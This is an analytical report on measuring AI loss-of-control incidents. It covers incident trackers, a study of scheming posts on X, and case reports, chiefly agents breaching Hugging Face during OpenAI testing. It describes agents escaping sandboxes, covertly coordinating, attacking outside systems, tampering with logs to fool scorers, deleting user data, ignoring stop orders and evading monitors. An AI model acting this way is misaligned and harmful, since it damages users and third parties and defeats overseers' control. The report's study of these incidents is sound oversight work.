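The evidence of harm in the model's explanation for the label seems to come from background events in the coverage, not from the typical case in the Observatory's records. The explanation refers to "cyberattacks on real individuals" and to coordinated unauthorised actions, which match two events in the news reports. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's story, mentions about 700 agents that worked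 together to attack the software repository Hugging Face, and two models that attacked real people during a cybersecurity test. Both events began in developers' or evaluators' tests. The model also tagged the harm as psychological and as harm to the public interest, although its explanation mentions injury and disruption of digital infrastructure.

The OECD's *AI Systems Accelerate Cybersecurity Risks and Real-World Incidents* has "incidents" in its title, but the monitor labelled the entry a hazard because the model that classified it found no report of actual harm. The article describes models, including Anthropic's Mythos, that are getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Hazard is the right label on that evidence, so searching titles for the word "incidents" would be misleading.

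The OECD's *AI Cybersecurity Tools Pose Imminent Global Risk, Prompting Regulatory and Insurance Shifts* also has the monitor's hazard label. The article was about how insurers and governments were responding to the same kind of model, and according to the summary, no major AI-driven cyber incident had yet occurred. This time the title, summary and label are consistent.

The two hazard entries describe much the same danger but are counted separately, while a single entry covers 300 cases. Both counts are correct if the unit is a news story. The total of 18,712 is therefore closer to a count of distinct stories about harm or possible harm than to a count of times AI hurt someone. This especially affects the hazard count, since a new model can prompt any number of articles about what it might do. The OECD states on each entry that the information does not represent its official views.

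### Grading the harm

A count weighted by severity would be more useful than a plain one, and MIT's tracker is meant to provide the weights. A language model rates each incident for ten kinds of harm, on a scale based on work at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test of how well models make these ratings.

Two people with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and independently rated each incident. The team measured their agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones. Kappa was 0.31 for severity of harm, which is conventionally considered only "fair" agreement, and 0.56 for the EU's risk levels.

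The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus ratings, and the team compared eight models with the consensus. Several matched or beat the human score on severity, but that score was only 0.31, which is easy to beat. The scores also aren't fully comparable, because the models' scores measure agreement with the consensus, while the human score measures how well two reviewers agreed before discussing their ratings.

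Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU's risk levels. The team asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to study the errors and suggest clearer instructions. With the new instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human score on every classification. But the team tested the instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to revise them, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. MIT plans a larger study, with separate incidents held back for checking, before it reclassifies the whole database.

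The reclassification will also make severity harder to track over time. If the average severity differs between an old chart and a new one, the incidents may have changed, or only the model that graded them, so comparisons will be reliable only within one version of the classifications.

Ten incidents are also too few to show how any model rates the most severe ones. If two experts reading the same reports can't agree on how severe an ordinary incident was, a small rise in average severity is little cause for alarm.

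### Searching X for disobedient AI

News reports are a particularly poor source for loss-of-control incidents because they rarely cover cases such as an agent deleting a programmer's files and lying about it. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) found that the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of the cases they collected from X. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute that runs the Loss of Control Observatory, and the UK's AI Security Institute paid for the prototype.

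The Observatory defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Because clear examples are rare, it counts anything "scheming-related", which includes misalignment without concealment and concealment without misalignment. For example, it counts an agent that openly ignores an instruction to stop, or one that claims to have run a test it never ran. An incident doesn't have to cause harm, so many are better understood as precursors.

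The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post matched if it mentioned AI, included a word associated with scheming or an expression of shock, and had an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The researchers used more than 1,000 keywords, including "lie", "delete", "rogue" and "yikes". The search returned 3,391,950 posts, nearly all of them irrelevant.

A cheap language model then screened the posts, with instructions to keep borderline ones because a later stage would be stricter. It kept 183,420 posts, or 5.4%.

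Next, Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, extracted the text from any screenshots, and gave the post a score from 0 to 9. Its instructions were to choose the lower score when in doubt, treat ambiguous cases as ordinary errors, and mark down jailbreaks, jokes, adverts, complaints about political bias, and conversations in which the user had encouraged the AI to "break free". 895 posts, about 1 in 205, scored 5 or more.

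| Score | What the post has to show | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant, or a joke, advert or hypothetical | Excluded |
| 1 | An ordinary error, a jailbreak or deliberate misuse | Excluded |
| 2 | A relevant claim with no evidence | Excluded |
| 3 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation is at least as likely | Excluded |
| 4 | Unusual behaviour with evidence, but gaps in the context or other plausible explanations | Excluded |
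| 5 | Clear evidence that makes an innocent explanation less likely, but it is partial, the behaviour is minor, or there are doubts about credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong and credible evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | The same, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
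| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

The only 8 went to an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a programming library with about 130 million downloads a month. When a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Shambaugh gave his own account, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which didn't explicitly call for such a post. Few of the other cases have this much supporting evidence.

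Nearly three quarters of the incidents, 516 of 698, received a 5, the minimum score for inclusion. If the researchers had required a 6, the total would have been 182. The total therefore depends heavily on the threshold they chose and on whether Claude scored posts near it consistently.

The scale also combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so a blurry screenshot of alarming behaviour and a perfect record of trivial behaviour can both score 5. If users learn to post fuller transcripts, average scores will rise even if the AI systems behave as before.

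### Merging the duplicates

Many people post about the same event, so the last step was to reduce the 895 posts to separate incidents. Software first grouped posts whose summaries used similar words, which left 809 groups. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days if their wording was at least slightly similar, which left 690 groups.

In February 2026, an agent built with OpenClaw, a popular framework for personal AI agents, began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, and continued after she told it to stop. This incident best shows why posts about the same event need to be merged. It accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, so without merging it would have made up an eighth of the total. The AI Incident Database also lists it, as Incident 1542, but its editors didn't add it until May or later.

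The researchers then reviewed every group of three or more posts. They call this review manual, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it. The program had merged six separate cases of Claude deleting different users' data, so the researchers split those cases up. Corrections like this brought the total to 698.

One of the corrections looks wrong. The program had put five posts about the coding tool Replit in one group, and the reviewers split them into five incidents. By their own description, four of the posts cover only two events, the deletion of a production database and the wiping of a codebase, with two posts on each. The fifth is a round-up of misbehaviour by several companies' agents. The database deletion also appears to be one that Fortune reported in July 2025, three months before the search period began.

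A few extra incidents hardly affect the total of 698, but they could matter more in the count for a single month. The Replit posts show that the Observatory dates an incident by when someone posted about it. If many people retell old stories, the count for a later month could rise, provided the wording differs enough or enough time has passed for the software to treat the stories as new. The method can also undercount, since nobody checked whether the software had wrongly merged separate events in the groups of two posts.

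### How good is the scoring?

To check the scoring, two experts independently graded 52 posts with the same rubric. Their agreement on the kappa statistic was 0.70, which counts as "substantial" and is far higher than the 0.31 in MIT's test of severity ratings. Shaffer Shane and colleagues then tried nine language models, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' consensus, at 0.77, and was also the most consistent across its runs. The team used it to score every post, so the rise between October and March can't be due to a change of scorer.

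The test is reasonable evidence that Claude applies the rubric much as the experts do, but weak evidence about how many of the 895 posts deserved their scores. The researchers picked the 52 test posts to include examples of each behaviour they were interested in, along with some irrelevant posts. In the real data, 99.5% of the posts that reached Claude scored below 5. If Claude wrongly gave one in every 500 harmless posts a score of 5, about 365 of the 895 posts, or two fifths, would be false reports.

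A sample of 52 posts is too small to measure an error rate that low. Even if all 52 had been harmless and Claude had passed none of them, its false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 6%, by the rule of three. The actual rate must be below 0.5%, because only 895 posts got through, but the test doesn't show whether it is close to that limit or close to zero. It would be better to draw a few hundred of the 895 posts at random and ask experts who didn't know Claude's scores how many they would have accepted.

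Even experts can't always tell what a post shows, and someone can fake a screenshot in minutes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reply that their instructions filter out the kinds of post most likely to contain fakes, and that nobody can doctor a link to a shared conversation. They compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report side effects of medicines. No single report is fully reliable, but together they can reveal a problem that deserves investigation. That seems right, though posts may be harder to follow up than Yellow Cards, because an investigator can examine a patient.

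Misread incidents are probably a bigger problem than faked ones. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have pursued its own goal or misunderstood the request. In one recorded incident, a Google coding tool asked to clear a cache erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. In another, Claude Code destroyed a live system that held two and a half years of students' work. The researchers concede that incompetence may explain the most damaging cases better than scheming does.

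Reports of several other incidents rely on what the AI wrote when its user confronted it. One agent wrote that its advice had shown a "control bias", and another that it had faked results "so you'd stop being angry". But chatbots often agree with accusations, and a model's account of its motives may not match what caused its behaviour. For a similar reason, Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise particular caution when the main evidence is the model's written reasoning, and the same caution should apply to confessions.

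The posts on X are good evidence that agents sometimes get around restrictions in practice. One Gemini agent changed a configuration file to give itself permission to write to a repository, and an agent that had lost its access to a chat service took over another agent's account to keep posting. Laboratory tests of scheming can be artificial, but these posts come from ordinary use, where nobody had set up a situation to provoke the behaviour. They are still anecdotes, and the researchers cite critics who argue that research on scheming has relied on anecdotes and confused capability with propensity.

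### Why did the count rise?

The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the search and 319 in the last 32 days, 4.9 times as many. The researchers' statistical tests confirm that this growth is far too large to be a chance fluctuation, but the tests can't show why it happened.

More discussion of AI can account for some of the growth in incidents, but not most of it. Posts that passed the first screening rose from 31,159 to 53,449, a factor of 1.7, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose by a factor of 1.3. The share of screened posts with credible evidence roughly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. In the study's model of daily counts, incidents grew by about 47% a month. Adjusting for the volume of related posts lowered the daily growth rate from 0.013 to 0.008, or about 27% a month.

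A harder problem to fix is the missing denominator, the number of agent sessions. Between November and March, developers released OpenClaw and at least eight new models, many of them designed to work as agents, and far more people may have been letting AI systems edit files and send emails. Suppose, for illustration, that users ran 1 million agent sessions in the first period and 5 million in the last, and that 1 session in 15,500 led to a credible post in both. The Observatory would have recorded about 65 incidents and then about 320, even though the agents had become no more likely to misbehave.

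Finding out whether newer models are more prone to scheming requires the rate per session, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method can't provide. The precursor sum, however, uses events per year, so a fivefold rise in misbehaviour means more risk even if greater use explains all of it.

Interpreting these counts requires knowing what fraction of incidents people report and whether that fraction is changing, and neither is known. Developers within companies often can't share transcripts, and less technical users may not recognise an incident when they see one. The researchers conclude that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, but nobody outside the AI companies can say whether it is three times higher or a thousand times higher.

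A constant undercount would not distort the trend, but there is reason to doubt that it was constant. The story of Yue's emails broke in the middle of the last 32 days. Merging removed the 112 posts about her inbox, but not posts from people who read about it and then shared a mishap of their own. The figure of 1.7 doesn't fully rule out this effect, because it covers all posts about AI misbehaviour, including jokes and complaints. Photographing a misbehaving agent and posting the evidence could have become common faster than posting about AI misbehaviour in general. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that greater attention to high-quality evidence could explain part of the rise.

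Relying on X alone adds to the uncertainty. People who post about AI there tend to be technology professionals and enthusiasts, so coding agents are over-represented, and agents used by hospitals or governments hardly appear. If X became less popular with programmers, the count could fall even as incidents increased. The researchers suggest adding Reddit and the programming site GitHub. A rise that appeared on several sites at once would be harder to attribute to changes in how people use one site.

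The search found no catastrophic incidents, and most of the harm was limited or reversible. The worst alleged harm was a murder-suicide, the subject of a lawsuit against OpenAI, in which a chatbot reportedly reinforced a man's delusions. It isn't clear that the chatbot was scheming. The count therefore helps to estimate how often precursors occur, but not how likely a precursor is to lead to a catastrophe.

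### Was July 2026 a record?

As of early October 2026, the latest monthly figure is for July. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents that month, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 so far in 2026. In one of them, an OpenClaw agent in Australia removed a stranger from a gym class waiting list so that its user could have the place. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) calls July's total a record.

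This appears to contradict the paper, which had already found 319 incidents in its final period. Both figures may be correct, because the periods differ. The paper's final period ran from 9 February to 12 March, 32 days across two calendar months, so July can still be the highest calendar month. The method may also differ. The news accounts give the same definition of an incident and the same source, posts on X, but no details of how the Observatory scored and merged the posts for July.

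Daily rates make the comparison easier. The figure for June is an estimate from the statement that July's total was almost double.

| Period | Incidents | Days | Incidents a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 13 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 | 314 | 88 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 32 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | About 160 | 30 | About 5 |
| July 2026 | More than 300 | 31 | About 10 |

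July's rate was about the same as in February and March. July would have needed 310 incidents to exceed that rate. If the method stayed the same, the steep winter growth had stopped by spring, and the count has not clearly reached a new high since.

The doubling from June to July also overstates the increase, because June seems to have been unusually low. Subtracting June and July from the 1,600 leaves about 1,140 incidents for January to May, or nearly 230 a month. Newspapers reported the total at the end of August, so it may include some of that month, but even with 300 incidents in August, the average for January to May would be about 170.

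Eastern Eye also reports that the Observatory classed a growing proportion of incidents as more severe, because of the degree of deception or misalignment. That would be more worrying than another rise in the total, if the grades reflect how the agents behaved and not just clearer screenshots. To find out, researchers would need to know how many sessions the agents ran and what happened in the ones nobody posted about. Only the companies that run the models have those records.

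## Case reports from developers, investigators and regulators

Companies sometimes publish part of these records, usually after something has gone wrong. A report on a single case can't show how often such things happen, but it can give the order of events, the cause and the moments when someone could have stopped it. Those details are relevant to the weakest part of the precursor sum, the chance that an event escalates to catastrophe. One good case can also be enough to show that something is possible, such as agents breaking out of a test and attacking another company.

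The company with the most to lose usually holds the evidence. It has the logs, decides whether to publish, and controls what outside investigators see. A case report is therefore more convincing when someone else, such as a victim, could have contradicted it.

### An espionage campaign that few could check

Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how hackers used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic linked the hackers to the Chinese state with high confidence. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each attack.

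Outsiders could check little of this. Anthropic didn't name the victims, and it left out the technical traces that security firms normally publish so that others can look for the same attacker. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, criticised that omission. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, doubted that attackers could get such reliable work out of models that often frustrate other users. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw the report as an attempt to scare politicians into regulating open models out of existence.

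Anthropic had something to gain from portraying its product as powerful and its investigators as alert. But it also had to tell customers that spies had used the product, and it disclosed that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The campaign probably happened roughly as described. The percentage of the work attributed to Claude is much harder to interpret. A model can carry out thousands of small operations while a person makes five decisions, so the model's share will look high even if those five decisions determined whether the attack succeeded. The percentage also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same group would have managed with ordinary hacking tools.

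### How far influence operations spread

Influence operations leave more public traces. Since May 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert campaigns that used its models. These reports are the most visible product of its after-release monitoring, which it prefers to testing models for persuasion. The first report covered five operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used the models for tasks such as writing and translating comments and articles.

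OpenAI grades the reach of such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company as an investigator.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform and one community |
| 2 | Several platforms or several communities, but not both |
| 3 | Several platforms and several communities |
| 4 | Mainstream media pick up its material |
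| 5 | Celebrities or politicians amplify it |
| 6 | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

None of the first five operations was graded above category 2. Outsiders can partly check these grades, since anyone who knows an operation's accounts or websites can see how many people responded to them. But outsiders can't check how many operations OpenAI missed, and OpenAI can't see operations that use other companies' models.

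The scale measures reach rather than persuasion, and it suits public posts better than conversations. A campaign that changed people's minds in millions of private chats might stay in the lowest category until someone noticed its effects. The low grades are decent evidence that the known campaigns of 2024 didn't reach a large audience, but weak evidence about what a campaign could do with the models of late 2026.

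### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. It suspected an AI agent acting on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The intruder turned out to be several hundred agents belonging to OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to find out whether the intrusion had affected its data.

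OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To see the models' full ability, the company had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products, and it relied on isolated environments to contain the agents. Many agents got stuck. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI hadn't intended the agents to communicate, but they had improvised a message board inside the company's research systems. Some had also found a way onto the internet, where they looked for material about the test.

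Their search led them to Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July because agents were interfering with the company's own research systems, not because it had detected the attack on Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When they told Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the break-in and found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July. If the agents had not interfered with OpenAI's systems, the company might have learned about the attack from Hugging Face.

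The rest came out in stages. Axios published *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) a week after the first announcement. OpenAI first described the message board at a security conference on 5 August (Fortune, 2026) and published its 37-page technical report on 26 August.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

That report showed that OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier, which is the main point of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents began leaving notes for one another in May. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet when they shouldn't have.

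On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board by the following day.

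The leaders in charge of the July response had not understood that a message board existed or why it mattered, although other staff had seen it in May and again in June. A count leaves out details like this. OpenAI had chances to catch the problem in May, June and July, but these chances weren't independent, because the same failure to pass on information weakened each later response.

### What the outside investigators added

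OpenAI also invited two non-profit groups that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted this with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. That belief may have come from confusing models with agents, since OpenAI had attributed the attack to two models, and one model can run as hundreds of agents. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

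Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

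More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. The investigators also found that agents had tampered with the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, always as small and obvious tests. The aim was to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

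All of these findings are based on material that OpenAI supplied, for a period and a list of questions that OpenAI had agreed to. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, which would make almost any group of agents look like attackers. OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts selected by whether the agent had used the message board, and the investigators revised their report substantially. They spent six days at the company, took no payment, and had no access to the main model.

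The investigators also had far too much to read, so for most of the analysis they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The broad findings don't depend on its analysis, because the investigators could check the numbers of agents and messages in other ways, but their account of what the agents were trying to do is less secure.

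### How close was it to something larger?

The breach was unusual in several ways. The agents were working without the normal safeguards, often on tasks that may have had no solution, and most ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. They were trying to get a passing score, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced little that helped them cheat, so activity against Hugging Face fell sharply without OpenAI intervening.

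OpenAI also claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. Wijk and colleagues couldn't test this claim because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from the investigation. It also excluded whether the agents would have done more serious harm in different circumstances, which an analyst would need to know to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

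More worryingly, the agents broke into a company even though none of their aims required harming it, so a safe-sounding goal offers little protection. Hundreds of agents also read the same messages and adopted one another's aims, so once a few had started the attack, most of the others joined. A monitor should count the breach as one event, because the 700 agents involved didn't decide to attack independently. But one such event can do far more damage than a single agent could.

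OpenAI could still shut the agents down, but not instantly. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reports that every workload using this family of models had stopped. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more version.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which seems fair because several steps of the loss-of-control path happened together: agents escaped, cooperated unnoticed and took over systems outside the company. The breach doesn't show that agents would try to make themselves impossible to remove, or that they would succeed. It is also only one event, so it gives a very imprecise estimate of how often such breaches happen. If breaches on this scale occur at random and one happens in a year, the 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about one in 40 years to more than five a year.

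### Other disclosures in 2026

The Hugging Face breach was one of several reported incidents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, in some cases as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes two further incidents. In one, agents invented human identities during security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and used them to try to manipulate people. In the other, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and some impersonated an administrator.

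Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months before it became public. If so, the number of disclosed cases depends on when companies choose to speak as well as on what their agents do. The Decoder reported after the Hugging Face breach that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. In September, METR's president argued to a Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

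### Means, motive and opportunity

METR had tried to collect such information before the summer's breaches. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them.

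METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It borrowed the structure of a criminal investigation and asked whether the agents had the means, whether they might have a motive, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity.

On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary for its supporters, adds that the agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. These findings came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and what the companies disclosed about their own use of agents.

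Evidence about agents' motives came largely from individual cases. METR collected incidents from public reports, the companies and its own tests, and graded each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection). Agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

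To test whether a misbehaving model would have the opportunity to evade monitoring, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's planning notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The most capable models still had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so METR judged that it would be very hard for them to get past the monitors as the researcher had.

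METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months as models improved.

The Hugging Face breach fits this picture quite well. Agents stuck on hard tasks overreached to get a passing score, the same motive METR had found, and they didn't survive OpenAI's investigation. The breach also suggests that METR was right to expect change, since the attack involved far more coordination than the word "small" implies. However, it isn't a clean test of the forecast, because OpenAI had started these agents itself and knew they were running, though not what they were doing.

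### What the companies could keep out

METR acknowledges that any company could leave its pilot, without METR disclosing it, at any point before the company approved the release of its private information. This creates the same problem as unpublished drug trials. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth left after a bad result.

The companies could also redact or anonymise private details, and METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies, but it stands by its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

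METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, but does not appear to have published one by mid-November. It did publish two assessments of Anthropic alone. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) was based on 11 weeks of work inside the company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded in the second assessment that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI.

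| METR's work | Evidence it saw | What the company could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Internal models and private information | Private details, or its whole participation |
| Hugging Face investigation, with Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | Private details, and anything outside the agreed questions |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal report only | Any part of the review, or all of it. Anthropic withheld nothing |
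| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic | 11 weeks of access by four researchers | Private details. Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence |

In the two Anthropic cases, greater access led to a report that readers were less able to check. Anthropic had little reason to censor comments on a document it had written itself. But the researchers who worked inside the company saw information that could help its competitors, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that the result was "missing too much". METR could at least disclose that the redactions affected its conclusions.

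In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The METR employees can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Mother Jones notes that they are still much less independent than bank examiners, because Anthropic grants the access and no law requires it.

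### What companies must report by law

Laws now require some disclosure, though mostly to governments and mostly after harm has occurred. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

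The code of practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for the companies that sign it. They have two days to make a first report of disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a single deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have covered some events that hurt nobody but showed a higher risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

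| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report goes to | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Near misses | Only as background to a serious incident | Only certain cases of deception by a model | Close to California's approach |
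| What the public sees | No routine publication of reports | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the office |

It is unclear whether any of these laws would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the Californian duty as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. It omits the law's clause on models that deceive their developers, which National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists.

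Lawyers could argue either way about whether that clause applies. The case for applying it is that ExploitGym wasn't designed to provoke deception and the agents falsified some records. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could deny that this deceived the company or showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches seems to fit better, although OpenAI never released the main model, and the Act mainly concerns models on the European market.

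One California requirement seems better suited to internal models. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Those summaries might have mentioned agents that were already escaping their test environments in May, if the writers knew about them. The penalty for failing to report an incident is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, for whom that is a small sum.

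In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hackings. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would widen the reporting duty, require independent testing during development and let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If California adopts them, the number of reported incidents will probably jump in the first year, even if agents behave no worse than before.

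## Tests of model capabilities and safeguards

Testers can give a model a task that a dangerous act would require and record whether the model succeeds, without waiting for an incident to occur or for a company to disclose one. They can often do this before the public has access to the model. By giving successive models the same task, they can also compare them, which incident counts and case reports rarely allow.

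### How a score becomes an indicator

Anyone making a biological weapon would have to plan experiments and work out why they failed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques and similar topics. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. AISI then put the questions to successive models, normally ten times each, and plotted the best score so far against the release date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, shows this score rising from roughly 23% in 2022 (about 40% below the experts) to roughly 61% (about 60% above them).

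The comparison with experts makes the score easier to interpret, but answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. AISI therefore also asks models to write complete protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment), and it has tried some of them in a real laboratory. Models began to write workable protocols in late 2024. They did worse at designing plasmids, the rings of DNA that genetic engineers use, because they could find the right sequences but often failed to join them in the right order. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, Bengio and colleagues say that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict real-world risk, a general problem they call an "evaluation gap".

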